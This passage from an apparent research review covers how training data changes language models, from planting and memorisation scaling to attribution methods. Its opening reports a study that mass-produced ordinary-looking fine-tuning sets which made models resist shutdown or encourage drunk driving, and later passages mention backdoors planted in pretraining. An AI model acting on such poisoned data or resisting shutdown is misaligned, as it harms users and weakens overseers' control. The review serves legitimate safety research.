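Training data can also change behaviour without describing it. In an earlier study, training on code with undisclosed security flaws made models give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for such cases. The researchers chose eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, encouraging drunk driving and writing as if in the nineteenth century. Their programs generated or selected sets of about 150 ordinary-looking questions and answers, fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on each set and kept the sets that made one of the behaviours more common. Of 9,119 candidates, 6,575 passed a second check by a stronger model. One set contains everyday questions unrelated to distress, but the model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated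 apologies.

The second check regraded the same stored answers, so it could correct grading errors but couldn't rule out a chance result from training. Some datasets lost their effect when the researchers trained on them again. Tests on other models are better evidence. When Ye and colleagues trained five other models on each dataset, 72% of the datasets raised the behaviour in all five.

However, the comparison was with the model before fine-tuning. In Ye and colleagues' human study, 67% of the datasets increased resistance to shutdown, though many had not been chosen for that purpose. They think fine-tuning may make models engage with such questions instead of giving a standard disclaimer. Comparing the fine-tuned models with models trained on randomly chosen ordinary examples would separate the effect of a particular dataset from that of fine-tuning in general.

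In that study, 21 machine-learning researchers read datasets and guessed which behaviour each one caused. They were right 63% of the time. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, because many datasets cause several behaviours. A version of GPT-5.6 was right 86% of the time, partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown". When only the intended behaviour counted as correct, the researchers scored 21% and the model scored 57%, while random guessing would score 12.5%.

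### What carries over to pretraining

Fine-tuning experiments can show that a certain kind of text can change a model in a certain way, but they are much less informative about how much of that text pretraining would require. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents for each claim, roughly as many texts as Bordt and Pawelczyk probably used for each invented passage. But the documents made up half of Slocum's training data, while Bordt and Pawelczyk's paraphrases were a tiny fraction of the pretraining run, and the pretrained model still got most of the questions wrong. The two studies' models also differed greatly in size, so the difference in results is not all due to dilution.

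Some findings agree across pretraining and fine-tuning. Repetition strengthens memory, varied wording makes facts easier to use, and descriptions of behaviour can change a model's choices. Kumar and colleagues found that their documents still changed the model's stated beliefs when the ones about exploitative users made up only 1% of the training tokens, about the share that Tice and colleagues used in pretraining. Tice's group also found that 500 million synthetic tokens in the last 1% of training changed the model's choices more than 5.5 billion spread over the whole run. Late planting, which is closer to fine-tuning, may therefore overstate the effect the same text would have if scattered through pretraining.

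Other findings depend on starting from a trained model. A fact can contradict a model's knowledge only once the model has some, so the Outlandish results cannot apply to the start of pretraining. A method that fails in fine-tuning may still work in pretraining. Allen-Zhu and Li, for example, got much better results when they mixed questions into pretraining than when they added them in fine-tuning.

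Researchers could make fine-tuning experiments more like pretraining by training the fine-tuned model on ordinary text for several thousand more steps before testing it. Planted items would then have time to fade, as they do in pretraining, and any effect that remained would be more likely to occur in pretraining too.

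## Whether small models predict large ones

Most planting experiments use models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, because researchers can rarely afford to pretrain larger ones. How useful a small model is depends on what someone wants to predict about a large one. Suppose four copies of each bridge date raise its log-probability by an average of 1.0 in a small model and 2.5 in a large one. The small model correctly predicts the direction of the effect but not its size, and it may not predict which dates the large model learns best. The direction may be enough for a developer deciding whether to remove duplicates, but someone worried that a large model will memorize their address needs a prediction about that address.

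### The same texts in models of different sizes

Wei and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter Hubble model memorised more than the 1-billion-parameter one at the same dose on every task, and they could measure memorisation at lower doses in the larger model. Both models trained on 500 billion tokens, so the smaller one had more data per parameter. It had about 22 times the amount the Chinchilla scaling law recommends for its size, while the larger one had 3.7 times. This comparison suits a developer choosing a model size for a fixed collection of text. For a developer who increases data along with size, a better comparison is between the small model trained on 100 billion tokens (4.4 times the recommended amount) and the large one trained on 500 billion.

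Chang and colleagues also trained OLMo models on their invented passages, and the immediate gain was larger with 7 billion parameters than with 1 billion. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) reports that the share of training text a model memorises rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the model's size. But the share differs greatly between model families, so a small model from one family may be a poor guide to a large model from another.

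Bordt and Pawelczyk trained models with 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters on the same planted material as their main model, which has 1.5 billion. The advantage on planted benchmark questions grew with size. The smaller models were less accurate on questions about the invented passages, although even the smallest could answer some. A program had adjusted the number of paraphrases to the main model's progress, so the comparison does not show how many a model of another size would need. The backdoor that makes a model repeat its prompt worked even in the smallest model, which fits Souly and colleagues' finding that a similar number of documents was enough to plant a backdoor at every size they tested.

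Larger models sometimes show smaller effects. In Harwani and Zheng's image classifiers, early random labels did much less lasting harm to larger networks. The trend can also depend on the number of copies. In Bordt and colleagues' earlier benchmark experiment, 4 copies of a question helped the largest model more than the smallest, but 144 copies helped the largest model less because it had less room to improve.

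### Effects that small models do not show

Bordt and Pawelczyk also planted 500,000 synthetic arithmetic word problems, which made up 0.09% of the training data and needed at most 10 steps to solve. They then tested the models on new problems. These are the results for the main model and for a model of the same size trained without the planted material:

| Steps needed | With planted problems | Without |
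|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 39.2% |
| 3 | 72.9% | 8.3% |
| 5 | 51.5% | 5.8% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 4.8% |
| 12 | 6.4% | 2.6% |

Random guessing would give 4.3%. The main model also gained slightly on problems longer than any in its training data. The 546-million-parameter model did worse than the main model but better than the larger model without planted problems. The 179-million-parameter model did poorly even on the easiest problems. A researcher who could train only the smallest model would probably have concluded that planting such problems is useless.

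Word-for-word recall can also appear suddenly as models grow. *Democratizing AI* (2025) trained several Llama models further on 200 documents. After six passes, models with 1 to 13 billion parameters had memorised less than 1% of the documents on average. At 70 billion parameters, Llama 2 had memorised 47% and Llama 3.1 67%. Nobody could have predicted this from the smaller models' results. The largest model, with 405 billion parameters, memorised more slowly than the 70-billion-parameter ones, probably because all sizes used the same training settings. It could also recite over 10% of the control documents before the experiment, so its raw score would overstate the effect of the additional training.

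Part of the jump may come from testing for exact recall. A model that gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.90 will generate the whole passage about 0.5% of the time, and at 0.99 about 60% of the time. A modest improvement in prediction can therefore look like a new ability. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) describes the same difficulty in comparing Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. It measures partial overlap with the original text because exact recall was too rare in the smaller model for a stable comparison.

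In the Hubble models, paraphrasing the biographies made personal details easier to retrieve from a name alone, but only at the larger size. A privacy team that tested only the smaller size might wrongly decide that training on several wordings of the same biography is harmless.

### Which sequences a large model memorises

Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested whether a developer could use a small model to find out which texts a large one will memorise. They used the Pythia models, which all trained on the same data in the same order. A sequence counted as memorised if a model given its first 32 tokens reproduced the next 32 exactly. The researchers treated the sequences that each smaller model had memorised as a prediction for the model with 12 billion parameters:

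| Parameters of the smaller model | Share of its memorised sequences that the 12B model also memorised (precision) | Share of the 12B model's memorised sequences that it found (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 95.6% | 19.7% |
| 410 million | 94.0% | 40.1% |
| 1.4 billion | 92.6% | 55.4% |
| 6.9 billion | 88.4% | 79.5% |

Biderman and colleagues care most about recall, because a missed sequence could mean training an expensive model that leaks private text, while a false alarm makes a developer discard a cheap trial model. They therefore advise against using small models to predict what large ones will memorize.

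Recall is low mostly because the small models memorise so little. The two percentages for the 70-million-parameter model imply that it memorised about 21% as many sequences as the 12-billion-parameter one, so its recall could not have exceeded 21%. It was 19.7%. Small models are therefore good at identifying some of the sequences that a large model will memorise, but a yes-or-no test gives no information about the rest. The small model's loss on those sequences might help to rank them. The high precision is also less impressive because nobody planted these sequences. Some are probably templates or simple patterns, like those that Huang, Yang and Potts found, which models of many sizes can continue.

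Partly trained versions of the large model did not reliably predict what it would memorise either. Biderman and colleagues tested a 12-billion-parameter model on sequences it had processed in the first 16% of its training. The checkpoint at that point could reproduce only half of those that the finished model would memorise. That share reached 92% only after 86% of the training, when stopping would save little compute.

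The loss gives an earlier signal. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) studied six Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each, it compared 64 sequences that the finished model had memorised with 64 that it had not. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average losses of the two groups separated within the first 1,000 steps, less than 1% of the training run. A classifier that also used gradients predicted memorisation better than the loss alone, especially for larger models and early checkpoints. Its inputs included how closely the update from training on a sequence matches the direction that would lower the loss on it.

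These predictions come from the model's own checkpoints, so the developer still has to start training the large model. Half of the sequences in the test were memorised, which makes the task easier than searching real training data. Suppose 1% of a collection will be memorised and a classifier is right 90% of the time on both memorised and unmemorised sequences. Only about 8% of the sequences it flags would be memorised.

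Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce 10 to 20% of the sequences that Biderman's group had listed as memorised, probably because of small numerical differences between the two groups' computers. If such differences can change whether a sequence counts as memorised, no small model can predict the answer perfectly. Two large models trained from different random starting parameters would probably memorise some different sequences too. Without a second training run at 12 billion parameters, we cannot tell how much of the missing recall comes from the difference in size.

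Findings also differ on whether larger models memorise faster. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) reported that larger models memorise faster and forget less. Eichin and colleagues confirmed that larger models forget less, but did not confirm that they memorise faster. The two results may be compatible, because Eichin and colleagues sampled from the sequences each model had memorised. The samples for larger models could therefore include harder sequences that the smaller ones never learned.

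*Position* (2026), a paper calling for more research on how models change during training, still lists predicting which particular sequences a model will memorise as an open problem. The total amount memorised is easier to predict. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) used an estimate of how much information a model can store per parameter to predict how much small models would memorise in total from synthetic data, with an average error of under 2%.

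### Choosing between training sets

Developers already use small models to choose training data. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested how well this works by training models of several sizes, up to 760 million parameters, on ten different datasets, including Wikipedia articles, books, research papers and formatted software documentation. For each of six collections of test text, they checked whether the datasets that gave a small model a low loss also gave the largest model a low loss.

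The correlation was high even for a model with 57 million parameters, trained with 175 times less compute. With 40 million parameters and 370 times less compute, it remained high on four collections but was weaker on the question-and-answer collections SQuAD and TriviaQA. Small models could be informative even when their answers were no better than guesses, because the loss still differed between datasets. Predictions for individual examples were less consistent. They correlated well for most items in HellaSwag, which tests choosing the right ending for a short text, but less well in SQuAD.

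These datasets differed greatly. A model of any size trained only on software documentation will predict ordinary prose badly, and a few such extreme cases can produce a high correlation between small and large models. Planting a few hundred documents changes the data far less, so the result does not show that small models would predict the effect of planting equally well.

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) set a harder test, in which many of the 25 datasets were variants of the same source with different filters or mixtures. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds and always with 100 tokens per parameter. They then tried to predict which dataset in each of the 300 pairs would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model on ten benchmarks. Choosing the dataset that did better at 150 million parameters was right for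 about 80% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Training the smaller model took about 2% of the compute needed for the larger one.

Ranking datasets at a single small model size fails when a different dataset is best for large models. Fitting a curve to results at several sizes could in principle predict such a reversal. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of doing this, and none gave better decisions than ranking at a single size with the same compute. The curves for different datasets often crossed, but it was hard to tell real crossings from random variation.

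How well small models predicted large ones depended heavily on the test. Small models predicted results on school science questions well, but they were little better than chance on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. On two programming benchmarks, small models solved too few problems for their accuracy to be useful. When Magnusson and colleagues measured the probability the models gave the correct solutions, the small models predicted about 80% of the pairs correctly. Measuring probability did not help on two mathematics benchmarks. Anyone using a small model to forecast the effect of planted items should therefore record log-probabilities as well as right and wrong answers.

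### Planting in full-scale runs

Developers can avoid extrapolation by planting items in the large model's own training data. Google did this with its 2023 language model, PaLM 2. It made canaries by recombining real documents in several languages, to study how memorisation differs between common and less common languages. But Google did not publish the model's size or the amount of training data, so other researchers cannot compare the results with those of smaller models.

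The Swiss project Apertus published models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens that included book passages repeated a known number of times. The training loss skipped some tokens, and the models did not recite even the most repeated passages. This suggests that such a loss can prevent recitation at full scale. The result does not show how much a 70-billion-parameter model with an ordinary loss would memorise.

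Biderman and colleagues estimate training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens. By this formula, the largest planting experiments compare as follows with Llama 3.1, an open model that Meta released in 2024:

| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute relative to the largest Hubble run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bordt and Pawelczyk, main model | 1.5 billion | 210 billion | 0.08 |
| Souly and colleagues, largest model | 13 billion | about 260 billion | 0.8 |
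| Wei and colleagues, largest Hubble model | 8 billion | 500 billion | 1 |
| Apertus, larger model | 70 billion | 15 trillion | about 260 |
| Llama 3.1, largest model | 405 billion | about 15 trillion | about 1,500 |

The best evidence about ordinary pretraining comes from runs with about 1,500 times less compute than a model from 2024. The gap to the strongest current models is almost certainly larger, though the companies that make them do not publish their sizes. The experiment in *Democratizing AI* reached 405 billion parameters, but it only added documents to a model that had already finished pretraining.

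### What an extrapolation would need

Bordt and colleagues' benchmark results show how easily a forecast from small models can go wrong. Including 4 copies of a question in the training data raised accuracy, relative to withheld questions, by 5.9 percentage points with 124 million parameters, 11.0 with 350 million and 15.6 with 774 million. A straight line fitted to these results against the logarithm of model size predicts a gain of about 19 points at 1.6 billion parameters, but the actual gain was 15.6. At 405 billion parameters, the line predicts 48.5 points. That would take accuracy above 100% even if the larger model answered only 52.1% of withheld questions correctly, as the 1.6-billion-parameter model did.

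A better forecast would fit the curve to several model sizes and hold out the largest to test the prediction. Researchers would also have to state the ratio of data to parameters. Bordt and colleagues used about 20 tokens per parameter in this comparison, whereas the smaller Apertus model trained on almost 1,900. Because of dilution, a curve fitted at the first ratio could be useless at the second. The best design would vary model size and data separately, as Hubble does, but with more than two values of each.

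Each model size also needs several runs. Magnusson and colleagues found that the accuracy of 1-billion-parameter models trained on the same dataset had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points across seeds. Subtracting the score on withheld items removes some of this variation, because an unusually good run will do better on both groups. But with only one run per size, nobody can tell whether the advantage in Bordt's experiment really levelled off between 774 million and 1.6 billion parameters.

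To predict the effects of particular items, researchers would also need to repeat the random assignment in every run, because they cannot measure an item's own effect from a single run. They could then estimate each item's effect at each model size and correlate the estimates across sizes. They should also correlate the estimates from two separate sets of runs at the larger size, because a small model is unlikely to predict a large model better than another large model does.

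Finally, researchers should publish the forecast, including the test and the margin of error, before anyone tests the large model. Otherwise they could choose whichever curve fits the results. Repeating a frontier training run for this purpose would be far too expensive, but a developer could plant the items in a run it already planned. Bordt and Pawelczyk suspect that developers rarely include such experiments for fear of harming the model, although neither their own run nor Hubble's showed a clear loss of general ability.

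## How attribution methods work without planting anything

Without planted items, researchers have to work backwards from a model's output to its training data. Some methods compare only the texts, others use gradients from the finished model, and the methods that need the most compute retrace or repeat the training.

### Matching words and counting names

BM25 is a standard formula for ranking search results. To look for the source of a model's answer that the carmaker Cadillac was founded in Detroit, a researcher would search the training data for the words of the question and answer. Rare words such as "Cadillac" add more to a document's score than common ones such as "city", repeating a word adds less each time, and long documents lose points. The formula doesn't use the model, so it would rank the documents the same way for a model that had never trained on them. A high rank therefore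 only makes a document a possible source of the answer.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents relevant to each question instead of ranking them. For a question about the poet Dante's birthplace, the relevant documents were those that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of questions with about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000.

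A document that mentions both names may not state the fact. Of the 300 documents the researchers read, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. The counts in BLOOM's training data also had a rank correlation of 0.97 with those in C4, a separate collection of web pages. BLOOM's accuracy would therefore rise with the counts in C4 too, so the correlation between accuracy and counts can't show which documents BLOOM learned from.

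The correlation also doesn't rule out confounding, as in the example of the Duchy of Veldan. A famous person's birthplace may be easy to infer from other text. Kandpal and colleagues checked whether questions about rare facts are harder and found that people did best on them. But those people could read background text, so the result doesn't show how easy the answers are to guess.

The researchers then trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4 and another on C4 without the documents that matched a sample of questions. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many matching documents. This is good evidence that those documents mattered as a group. But removing them took out about 30% of C4, including everything else they contained about the same people and places, and the second model trained for 30% fewer steps. A comparison with similar questions whose documents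 stayed in the data would have shown how much of the drop came from the shorter training.

### The influence function

An influence function estimates how the loss on a query would change if one document were missing from the training data. The query is a prompt together with the output to be explained. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted the method from statistics to machine learning.

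Suppose training has found the parameters θ that minimise the average loss on n documents. At the minimum, the average gradient is zero. Now give document z a small extra weight ε. Its gradient, ε∇L(z), pushes the parameters away from the old minimum until the gradients of all the documents balance again. How far they move depends on the Hessian, H, a table of second derivatives that shows how quickly the average gradient changes as the parameters change. For a small shift Δθ, the new balance is

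H Δθ + ε∇L(z) = 0, so Δθ = −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Removing the document means changing its weight by −1/n. Multiplying the resulting shift by the gradient of the query q gives the change in the query's loss:

change in loss on q ≈ (1/n) ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The score is therefore the query gradient times the inverse Hessian times the training gradient. A positive score means removing the document would raise the loss on the query.

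A model with two parameters, a and b, shows what the Hessian adds. It trains on 100 documents, each containing one number. Eighty documents affect only a, and the other 20 affect only b. Each document's loss is half the squared difference between its number and the parameter it affects. In each group, half the documents contain 1 and half contain −1, so training sets both parameters to the average, 0. The model answers the query with a + b, which is 0. The correct answer is 1, so the query's loss is 0.5 and its gradient is (−1, −1).

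Two documents containing 1, one from each group, have gradients (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and the dot product of either with the query gradient is 1. Without the Hessian, the two documents seem equally important. But 80% of the documents constrain a and only 20% constrain b, so the Hessian has 0.8 and 0.2 on its diagonal, and its inverse has 1.25 and 5.

| Removed document | Score | Predicted rise in query loss | Actual rise after retraining |
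|---|---|---|---|
| One of the 80 that affect a | 1.25 | 0.0125 | 0.0127 |
| One of the 20 that affect b | 5 | 0.0500 | 0.0540 |

Koh and Liang say the inverse Hessian measures the other documents' resistance to the removal. They found a similarly close match for a simple classifier of handwritten digits.

### When many documents state the same fact

The score estimates the effect of removing one document. If all 20 documents that affect b contained 1, training would set b to 1, and each document's gradient and score would be zero. These scores are correct, because removing any one document would change nothing, but removing all 20 would leave the model with no information about b. Similarly, if a fact were planted 64 times, the influence score of a single copy could be close to zero, while a comparison with withheld facts measures the effect of all 64 copies.

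Adding up the scores does not solve the problem. In the original example, the ten documents that contain 1 and affect b have a combined predicted effect of 0.5, but removing all ten would raise the query loss by 1.5, because each removal makes the next one matter more. Basu, You and Feizi proposed a correction for groups in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019), which improved the estimates for linear models.

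Common facts in real training data may have the same problem. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) found that when a fact's two names appeared together in 10,000 or more documents, a smaller share of the top-ranked passages stated the fact. They suggest that the model learned these facts early, which left only small gradients by the end of training, although some badly formed questions also contributed.

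### Making the calculation affordable

The Hessian of a model with 8 billion parameters has 64 quintillion entries, too many to store, let alone invert. Researchers use several approximations.

Plain gradient similarity leaves out the Hessian and compares the training gradient directly with the query gradient. This takes little compute, but as in the two-parameter example, it ignores how strongly other documents constrain each parameter.

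*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) treats the network as if its output changed linearly with its parameters. Each document's gradient then works like a list of features in logistic regression, a simple classifier for which statisticians already have a good formula for estimating the effect of removing one example. TRAK shortens the gradients by random projection, which replaces billions of numbers with a few thousand random combinations of them while roughly preserving how similar any two gradients are. It then averages the results over several trained models.

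TrackStar, the method of Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, works in four steps:

- It divides each part of the gradient by its typical size, so that a few unusually large parts don't dominate.
- It projects the gradient down to 65,536 numbers.
- It reduces the weight of patterns shared by many gradients, especially those that come from the wording of the question template.
- It scales every gradient to the same length, because long, irrelevant documents would otherwise rank highly.

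The researchers could then score all 365 million passages in C4 for a model with 8 billion parameters. The stored gradients took up 87 terabytes, but they can be reused for any new query.

K-FAC keeps more of the Hessian's structure. It treats each layer separately and builds that layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces 281 trillion entries with about 34 million. K-FAC achieves this reduction by ignoring connections between layers and assuming that inputs and output gradients vary independently.

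In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 attribution methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned models. Methods that used the same kind of information, such as gradients or shared words, agreed moderately on how to rank the training documents. Methods that used different kinds agreed little, so the ranking depends on the choice of method, and the methods can't all be good estimates of the same effect.

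### What the score estimates in a neural network

The derivation assumes that training has reached the single lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss. Neural networks have many low points, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, compared influence scores with actual retraining and found three main reasons for the mismatch:

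- The formula starts from the finished model's parameters, while retraining starts from random ones and may end up somewhere else.
- The Hessian often has no usable inverse. Researchers fix this by adding a constant to its diagonal, which has the same effect as penalising any move away from the current parameters.
- An unfinished model would keep changing with more training even if no document were removed.

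Errors from the linear approximation and from computing the inverse were at least ten times smaller for most networks. Bae and colleagues conclude that the scores are instead good estimates of how the model would change if it stopped fitting one document but kept its other predictions close to the current ones. These estimates are useful for finding mislabelled examples, but they can differ greatly from the difference between training with and without a text, which a planting experiment estimates.

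The standard formula also does not account for when the model trained on a document, because it computes every gradient at the final parameters. Two identical documents get the same score even if one appeared in the first step and the other in the last, although planting experiments show that the later one usually has a stronger effect on the final model.

A document can also score highly without stating the fact. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues asked a model where Alemayehu Shumye died, and it correctly answered Addis Ababa, the capital of Ethiopia. The top-ranked passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have guessed the city from the name, in which case the passage could have contributed to the answer.

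### Repeating the training

Datamodels estimate the effect of removing data by actually removing it. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data and record each model's output on the query. They then fit a regression that predicts the output from the list of included documents:

predicted output = sum of the scores of the included documents

The scores are the regression coefficients. Each model's training data is chosen at random, as in a planting experiment, but the documents are real and researchers can choose the query afterwards. Park and colleagues note that accurate datamodels may require tens or hundreds of thousands of training runs. They use datamodels as a reference for faster methods and report that TRAK can match the accuracy of datamodels on small image and language tasks with 100 to 1,000 times less computing time.

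Training runs on the same dataset differ in their random starting parameters and data order, so datamodels predict the average result. A developer may instead want to know what one particular model would have done without a document. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) fixes all the random choices, so the finished model depends only on the weight of each document. It then works backwards from the query's loss through every training step, calculating how a small change in each document's weight would have affected that loss. This gives the exact influence function for that training run, without assuming that training reached a minimum.

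To test the method, they removed random sets of 1% of the data, retrained the model and compared its actual losses with the predicted ones. The rank correlation was 0.97 for fine-tuning Gemma 2B, while older methods did no better than chance. The predictions became less accurate as they removed more data, because even an exact influence function is a linear approximation.

MAGIC works only if a small change in the data has a smooth effect on the model, and developers sometimes have to modify the training procedure to achieve this. Each query also takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For the 8-billion-parameter Hubble model trained on 100 billion tokens, that would be 23,000 to 38,000 GPU-hours.

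### Following a change through later steps

Other unrolling methods also follow the effect of a document through the rest of training, but use more approximations. If the model trained on document z at step s and training ended at step T, the estimated effect of removing z is

η ∇L(q)ᵀ (I − ηH) … (I − ηH) ∇L(z)

with one bracket for every later step. The formula uses the gradient of z at step s and the gradient of q at the end, and each η and H has the value for its own step. I stands for no change. Each bracket shows how much of the change from document z survives one more step. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the Hessian of the two-parameter example, a step preserves 92% of a change to a and 98% of a change to b. After 100 steps, 0.02% of the change to a is left and 13% of the change to b. Unlike the standard influence function, this formula therefore accounts for some forgetting.

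In May 2026, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, examined where such estimates go wrong. Existing methods assumed the simple update rule in the formula above, although most developers use AdamW, which averages recent gradients and rescales the step for each parameter. The researchers derived a version for AdamW and compared both with the results of leaving an example out of one step and repeating the rest of training. The table gives the rank correlations:

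| Model | Learning rate | Formula for simple updates | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 0.0001 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Most of the remaining error came from the linear approximation at each step. This error grew with the learning rate and the number of steps remaining, so the estimates were least reliable for examples from early in training. Pretraining is probably a much harder case. The shorter Hubble runs lasted 48,000 steps, with a peak learning rate of 0.0004.

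Developers rarely save the model after every step, so a less demanding approach uses only the saved checkpoints. In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) measured how far each example moved Pythia models towards their final parameters. In the smallest model, the checkpoint estimates correlated with the exact values at 0.62 early in training and 0.95 late. Literary texts contributed more early on, and texts about science and computing contributed more later. This method doesn't use a query, so it can't identify the source of a particular answer.

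### Training order as a natural experiment

A natural experiment uses random variation that someone else created for another purpose, such as the shuffling of training data. Lesci and colleagues used the shuffled order to measure memorisation in the Pythia models without retraining them.

The simplest estimate would compare a batch that the model has trained on with held-out text that it never trains on. But the batch may be harder to predict, either by chance or because the developers prepared the two sets differently. Lesci and colleagues therefore used difference-in-differences, a method from economics that compares changes instead of levels:

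effect = (batch later − batch just before training on it) − (held-out text later − held-out text at the earlier time)

Suppose the average log-probability of the batch rises from −2,100 to −2,040, while that of the held-out text rises from −2,080 to −2,030. The batch gained 60 points and the held-out text gained 50. The held-out text's gain is an estimate of how much the model would have improved on the batch without training on it, so the estimated effect of that training is an increase of 10 points. Comparing only the later values would give a decrease of 10, because the batch started 20 points lower.

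This step requires that the model would have improved equally on both sets without training on the batch. Random shuffling makes this plausible, and a constant difference in difficulty between the sets does not bias the estimate. The model must also not have seen the batch's text earlier in training. If a near-copy appeared earlier, the model would already have learned part of the text, and the estimate would cover only the additional encounter. Lesci and colleagues used models trained on data with duplicates removed.

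They scored about 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones at 96 checkpoints. The smallest model, with 70 million parameters, had no measurable memory of a batch after further training steps. Larger models retained more, and the average effect levelled off after about 25,000 steps. But many batches had no detectable effect by the end of the first pass through the data. The pattern across batches in the 410-million-parameter model predicted the pattern in the 12-billion-parameter model well. Such averages seem easier to predict from small models than the particular sequences a large model will reproduce, which Biderman and colleagues could not predict reliably.

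The method relies on random assignment, as planting does, but the researchers did not intervene in training. It works only if the developers publish their checkpoints and data order. Researchers can't choose the texts or how often each one appears, so they can't measure how many copies of an invented fact a model needs to learn it. The estimate is an average for texts from the same part of training, so it can't show which document led to a particular answer.

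Banaei and colleagues used a similar subtraction in their planting experiment, but took the baseline from a second model trained without the planted documents rather than an earlier checkpoint. They still had to assume that the planted and withheld documents would have gained equally on average without planting. The coin toss within each matched pair makes this assumption plausible.

Developers sometimes create another natural experiment when they randomly split a collection into training and test sets. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) used such a split of Wikipedia to estimate how giving documents more weight in training affects memorisation. The paper reports that, in a 7-billion-parameter model, the effect was small compared with the natural variation between datasets. This matters legally because *The New York Times* alleged in its case against Microsoft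 that its articles had received extra weight in training.

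## How attribution scores fare against planted and removed facts

Researchers can test attribution scores only where they know which text a model learned from. To create such cases, they have taught models invented facts, so that only the documents about those facts can be the source. They have also removed the text about real facts and retrained the model to see whether it still learns them.

### Invented facts in known documents

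Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, introduced a benchmark called CATT. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model, on 50 made-up functions, each of which returns one fixed value whatever the input. The functions' names and values were new symbols that the researchers added to the model's vocabulary, so the model could not have learned them in pretraining. Another language model wrote documents about each function in seven formats, such as tutorials and cheat sheets. The test prompts, such as "The output of f7(67) is", used a wording and a range of inputs that the researchers had kept out of the documents. With five or more documents per function, the fine-tuned model always answered correctly.

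Each attribution method then ranked all the training documents for each question. If a function had 50 documents, the researchers took the 50 highest-ranked documents and calculated what share of the function's documents were among them. This share is the recall, which would be 0.02 for a random ranking.

The researchers varied the number of documents per function from 1 to 50 but kept training at about 1,000 steps. The model made 200 passes through the data when each function had one document and 4 passes when each had 50. In both cases it trained on about 200 texts about each function, counting repeats, so only the number of different documents changed. In a second version, they paired every document with a distractor, a single line such as "The output of g7(12) is v7". This line has the same form as the question and ends in the right value, but describes a different function.

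| Method | 1 document per fact | 10 documents | 50 documents | 50 documents, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, gradients shortened to 4,000 numbers | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| TRAK, gradients shortened to 126,976 numbers | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| EK-FAC (K-FAC with a correction) | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| TrackStar | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Plain gradient similarity | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
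| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

Much of TRAK's collapse comes from shortening the gradients to 4,000 numbers, the width its developers had used. With longer gradients, it still found half of the documents when 50 documents taught each fact. Some decline is also expected, because when 49 other documents teach the same fact, each document's correct influence score is close to zero and small errors determine the ranking.

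BM25 did well without using the model, because each function's name appears only in that function's documents. CATT can therefore show that a method fails to find the documents, but not that a successful method detected their effect on the model. Yu and colleagues say future benchmarks need questions that cannot be solved by matching words.

### Why averaging buries the evidence

Most gradient methods compute one gradient for a whole document from the average loss over its tokens. A CATT document has about 240 tokens, and only a few of them give the function's value. If ten do, they supply about 4% of the terms in the average, and the rest come from tokens that have little to do with the fact.

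The usual loss, called cross-entropy, makes this worse. Once the model has learned the value, it gives the correct token a probability p close to 1, which leaves that token with a tiny gradient. Yu and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with the negative log-odds, −log(p / (1 − p)). The two gradients point in the same direction and differ only in size:

gradient of cross-entropy = (1 − p) × gradient of negative log-odds

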